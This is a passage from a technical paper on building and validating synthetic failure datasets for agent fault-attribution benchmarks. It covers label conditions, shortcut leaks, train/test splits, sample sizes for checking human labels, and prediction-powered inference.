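4. The labels don't depend on any method that the dataset will test.
5. People confirm, on a sample of logs, that the injected step is a real fault.

Injected labels meet the fourth condition almost automatically, but labels from language models often don't. Another part of CatchBench tests methods for finding permissions that an agent doesn't need. Two language models labelled some of its data, and a permission counted as unnecessary only if both models labelled it that way. When the same two models were tested, each was therefore bound to find every permission labelled unnecessary. They scored 82% and 96% on F1, which combines misses and false alarms, while a model that hadn't helped label the data scored 70%.

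### Two sets that did not pass

Zhao and colleagues built two injected sets and tested them against these conditions. The first uses 188 successful runs of coding agents and a record of which earlier step each step depends on. If an agent edits a file at step 5 and reads it at step 8, step 8 depends on step 5. In 82 runs, a program redirected one such link to an older step, as if the agent had used an outdated version of the file. In the other 106, it deleted a link. The agents did not run again after the change.

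In the original records, every step that uses a file links to the previous step that used it. Both changes break this pattern. A program that only looked for the broken link found the altered step in all 188 runs and raised no false alarms on the 188 unaltered copies. The ordinary test results had not revealed this shortcut. The set looked difficult because the best method in the comparison found the altered step in only 31% of runs.

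The second set uses customer-service runs. A program replaces one value in a tool call, such as an order number, with a value from another run, then recomputes all the links from the new text so that no broken link remains. Six simple programs that checked for traces of the editing, such as an unusual format or position, did about as well as random guessing. But Zhao and colleagues had shown for only three of the six that the program would detect a leak if there were one. They had also adjusted the injection method after seeing earlier results of the same checks.

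| Condition | File links | Values in tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Documented type of fault | Met | Undetermined |
| No trivial detection | Failed | Undetermined |
| Similar runs with and without injection | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Labels independent of the methods tested | Met | Met |
| Human confirmation | Not met | Not met |

The second set also had too few places for one kind of fault, an outdated value, which the program could insert at only 16 points in 6 of the 660 runs. Zhao and colleagues therefore use both sets only to study how methods react to a known change, and draw no conclusions from them about how well those methods find failures. This is strict, especially for the second set, but when a check might be unable to detect a leak, finding none is weak evidence that none exists.

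Testing a method that should succeed is as useful as testing one that should fail. An early version of the scoring program for the second set removed the altered step from the list of possible answers, so every method scored zero. The researchers discovered the mistake because one method, a program designed to recognise the injected fault, should have found it every time.

These checks have to cover each data source separately. In CatchBench's permission data, one of six sources always listed the necessary permission first. A rule that flagged every permission after the first found the 510 unnecessary permissions in that source without mistakes but did far worse on the other sources, so a combined score would have hidden the problem. In *Who&When Pro*, the point where the recorded reasoning stops reveals the errors in the ALFAgent part, but not in the rest of the dataset.

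Fault attribution also requires that the injected error caused the run to fail, which the five conditions do not cover. Reruns without the injection should therefore be a sixth condition.

### Source runs and splits

Injection can produce many failures from the same successful run, but these failures are not independent. If a dataset has ten logs from each of 100 runs, and a judge's results on logs from the same run have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 logs carry about as much information as 270 independent ones. If every log is labelled with its source run, researchers can account for this by resampling all the logs from a run as a group when they calculate a confidence interval, as Xu and Gao do with logs from the same task.

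Zhao and colleagues left *Who&When Pro* out of CatchBench because of the missing source identifier and because its documentation doesn't record which earlier steps each step depends on. Methods that use these links would have had to guess them.

Splitting failures from the same source run between the training and test sets can also leak answers. Suppose two failures come from the same successful exhibition run, one with an error at step 3 and the other with an error at step 7. The second log contains the correct version of step 3, so a judge trained on it could find the error in the first log by detecting where the two differ, without understanding the task. If every run supplied two failures and a random split put 80% of the logs in the training set, about 80% of the test logs would have the other failure from their run in the training set.

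Jin and colleagues avoided this when they split the 6,257 text logs of *Who&When Pro*. They grouped the logs by benchmark, question and reference answer, then put each group entirely in the training set (5,006 logs) or the test set (1,251 logs), so no question appears in both. This grouping keeps failures from the same run together even without a source identifier, because they must share a question. AFTraj's official split keeps each successful run together with the failures made from it.

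Splitting a dataset by task still leaves the same agent frameworks and injection procedure in both the training and test sets. Dataset makers could add a second test set from a framework that they leave out of training.

Publishing the successful source runs would also help people who train judges. Jin and colleagues' method needs successful runs for comparison, and since the *Who&When Pro* training logs were all failures, they took 1,044 successful runs from their own dataset. However, it is safer to keep the source runs for the test logs private, because a program could often find the injected error by looking for the first difference between a test log and its source run.

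Every release also needs a fixed version number. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues found one public copy of *Who&When Pro* with 10,784 logs and 17 types of error, and a page for another copy that listed more than 13,500 logs and 18 types. The paper describes 12,326 logs and 18 types. Two teams could therefore report results on *Who&When Pro* after using different logs.

### How many labels should people check?

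If a share e of the labels is wrong, the chance that n random checks find no wrong label is (1 − e)ⁿ. The largest error rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

Finding no errors in 60 checks puts the error rate below about 5%, and finding none in 300 puts it below about 1%. Finding a few errors raises these limits considerably.

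| Wrong labels found | Upper limit after 60 checks | Upper limit after 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 12.4% | 2.6% |

At Who&When's pace of 27 minutes per log, 60 checks take 27 hours and 300 take 135 hours. This is feasible even for a dataset of 10,000 logs, because the number of checks depends on the limit the makers want to establish and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

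The limit applies only to the collection the sample came from. In Aegis, for example, wrong labels are probably much more common in logs from DyLAN than in logs from LLM Debate. Establishing a 5% limit for each of its six frameworks would require 60 clean checks per framework, or 360 in total.

The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every wrong label, but people who can see a proposed label may accept it too easily. One way to measure this is to change some labels on purpose, mix those logs in with the others, and count how many of the changed labels the checkers catch. If they catch only half, finding no wrong labels in 60 logs puts the error rate below about 10%, not 5%.

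These limits cover only mistakes a reader can see. To check whether the injected error caused the failure, the makers have to rerun the sampled logs without that error.

### Correcting machine labels with a human sample

Human labels can also correct a score calculated from machine labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general method for combining a small set of trusted labels with a large set of predictions.

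Suppose researchers want to know how often a judge finds the right step in natural failures. They have N logs with machine labels only, and n other logs with both machine and human labels. For each log, f is 1 if the judge agrees with the machine label and 0 if it doesn't. Y is 1 if the judge agrees with the human label and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

accuracy = (average of f over the N logs) − (average of f − Y over the n logs).

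The first average is precise but may be biased, because the machine labels contain mistakes. The second average measures this bias on the logs that people have also labelled. Subtracting the second average from the first removes the bias, even if the machine labels systematically inflate the judge's score, for example because a similar model produced them.

With 5,000 machine-labelled logs and 200 human-labelled ones, the calculation might go as follows:

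- The judge agrees with the machine label on 53% of the 5,000 logs.
- On the 200 logs, f and Y differ in 30 cases, or 15%. In 18 of them, the judge is right according to the machine label but wrong according to the human one. In the other 12, it is the other way round.
- The average of f − Y is therefore (18 − 12)/200, or 3 percentage points.
- The corrected accuracy is 53 − 3 = 50%.

The standard error is √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N), where σ² stands for the variance of the quantity in brackets. In the example it is

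√(0.149/200 + 0.249/5,000) = 2.8 points,

which gives a 95% margin of 5.5 points on either side. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 6.9 points. About 310 human labels would be needed to match the combined estimate, so the 5,000 machine labels save roughly 110 human ones, or 50 hours of work at Who&When's pace.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 logs, so adding more machine labels would hardly help, but better ones would help a lot. If the machine labels are poor, the combined estimate can be less precise than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying f by a weight λ in both averages. It uses the data to choose λ between 0, which ignores the machine labels, and 1, which gives the original method.

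The table shows how many human labels alone would give an estimate as precise as 200 human and 5,000 machine labels together. The numbers apply when the machine labels are wrong equally often in the judge's favour and against it, and the tuned method finds the best weight.

| f and Y differ on | Judge right on 50%, original | Judge right on 50%, tuned | Judge right on 30%, original | Judge right on 30%, tuned |
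|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of logs | 830 | 900 | 720 | 790 |
| 15% | 310 | 380 | 270 | 330 |
| 25% | 190 | 260 | 160 | 240 |

When the difference is 15%, the original method stops helping once the judge's accuracy falls below about 20%. Many judges score that low on long logs, so the tuned version is safer.

#### Savings in practice

Tests with real model judges have produced smaller savings than the example. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared pairs of coding agents on the same programming tasks. Language models judged whether each agent had solved a task, and automated tests supplied the trusted labels. Li ran the same analysis on web agents, using expert labels. The table gives the average width of the 95% interval for the difference between two agents when 80 tasks had trusted labels.

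| Method | Coding agents | Web agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels only | 14.9 points | 15.8 points |
| Original method | 19.8 | 17.6 |
| Tuned method | 14.2 | 13.8 |

The original method made the intervals wider in both cases. The tuned method made them 5% narrower for coding agents, equivalent to about eight extra labels, and 13% narrower for web agents. Judges help less with comparisons than with a single success rate because two agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. For a single rate, the ideal saving was equivalent to 13% more labels for coding agents and 64% more for web agents. Li's judges decided whether a run had succeeded, so the savings for fault attribution could differ.

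When only 20 tasks had trusted labels, the tuned intervals were also slightly too narrow and contained the true difference in about 90% of simulations instead of 95%.

#### Both samples must come from the same population

The correction is valid only if the human-labelled logs are a random sample of the same population as the machine-labelled ones. The method therefore works for natural failures that a machine has labelled, but it can't turn a score on injected failures into a score on natural ones. A natural log has no injection record, so there is no f to compare with the human label. People could label 200 injected failures instead, but this would only correct the judge's score on injected failures.

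Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to a few cases where the samples differ in a known way. For instance, if one sample contains more coding tasks than the other, researchers can weight the logs differently. This requires that logs that look alike have the same answer on average in both samples, and surface cues give good reason to doubt that injected and natural failures meet this condition.

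Li's results show that a correction can fail badly even between two versions of an agent. One judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, accepted between 7.5% and 95% of the failed solutions, depending on which agent had written them. When Li measured the judges' error rates on an older agent and used those rates to correct a newer agent's scores, the average error of the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Li used an older correction formula that amplifies random noise, but simulations suggest that noise alone would have less than doubled the error.

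The data behind ReCast come close to what prediction-powered inference needs. Jin and colleagues had three language models label 1,496 natural failures. All the valid answers agreed on 766 logs, two of three agreed on another 346, and the remaining 384 went to manual review. Those 384 can't serve as the human sample because they are the logs on which the models disagreed most. Experts would instead have to label 200 logs drawn at random from all 1,496, without seeing the machine labels. With the same 15% difference as before, the original method would then be about as precise as 265 human labels.

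### What to report

A synthetic failure dataset should come with:

- a version number, and for every log the source run, the task, the models and the exact change that the makers made;
- the failure rate in reruns without an injection, for each agent framework;
- the replay certificate that Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose, if the makers used replay;
- the results of Xu and Gao's four tests, for each framework;
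- the number of labels that people checked, how the makers chose them, what the checkers could see, and how many labels were wrong;
- training and test sets that share no task, and a further test set from a framework absent from training;
- scores on natural failures next to those on injected ones, with intervals that treat logs from the same source as a group.
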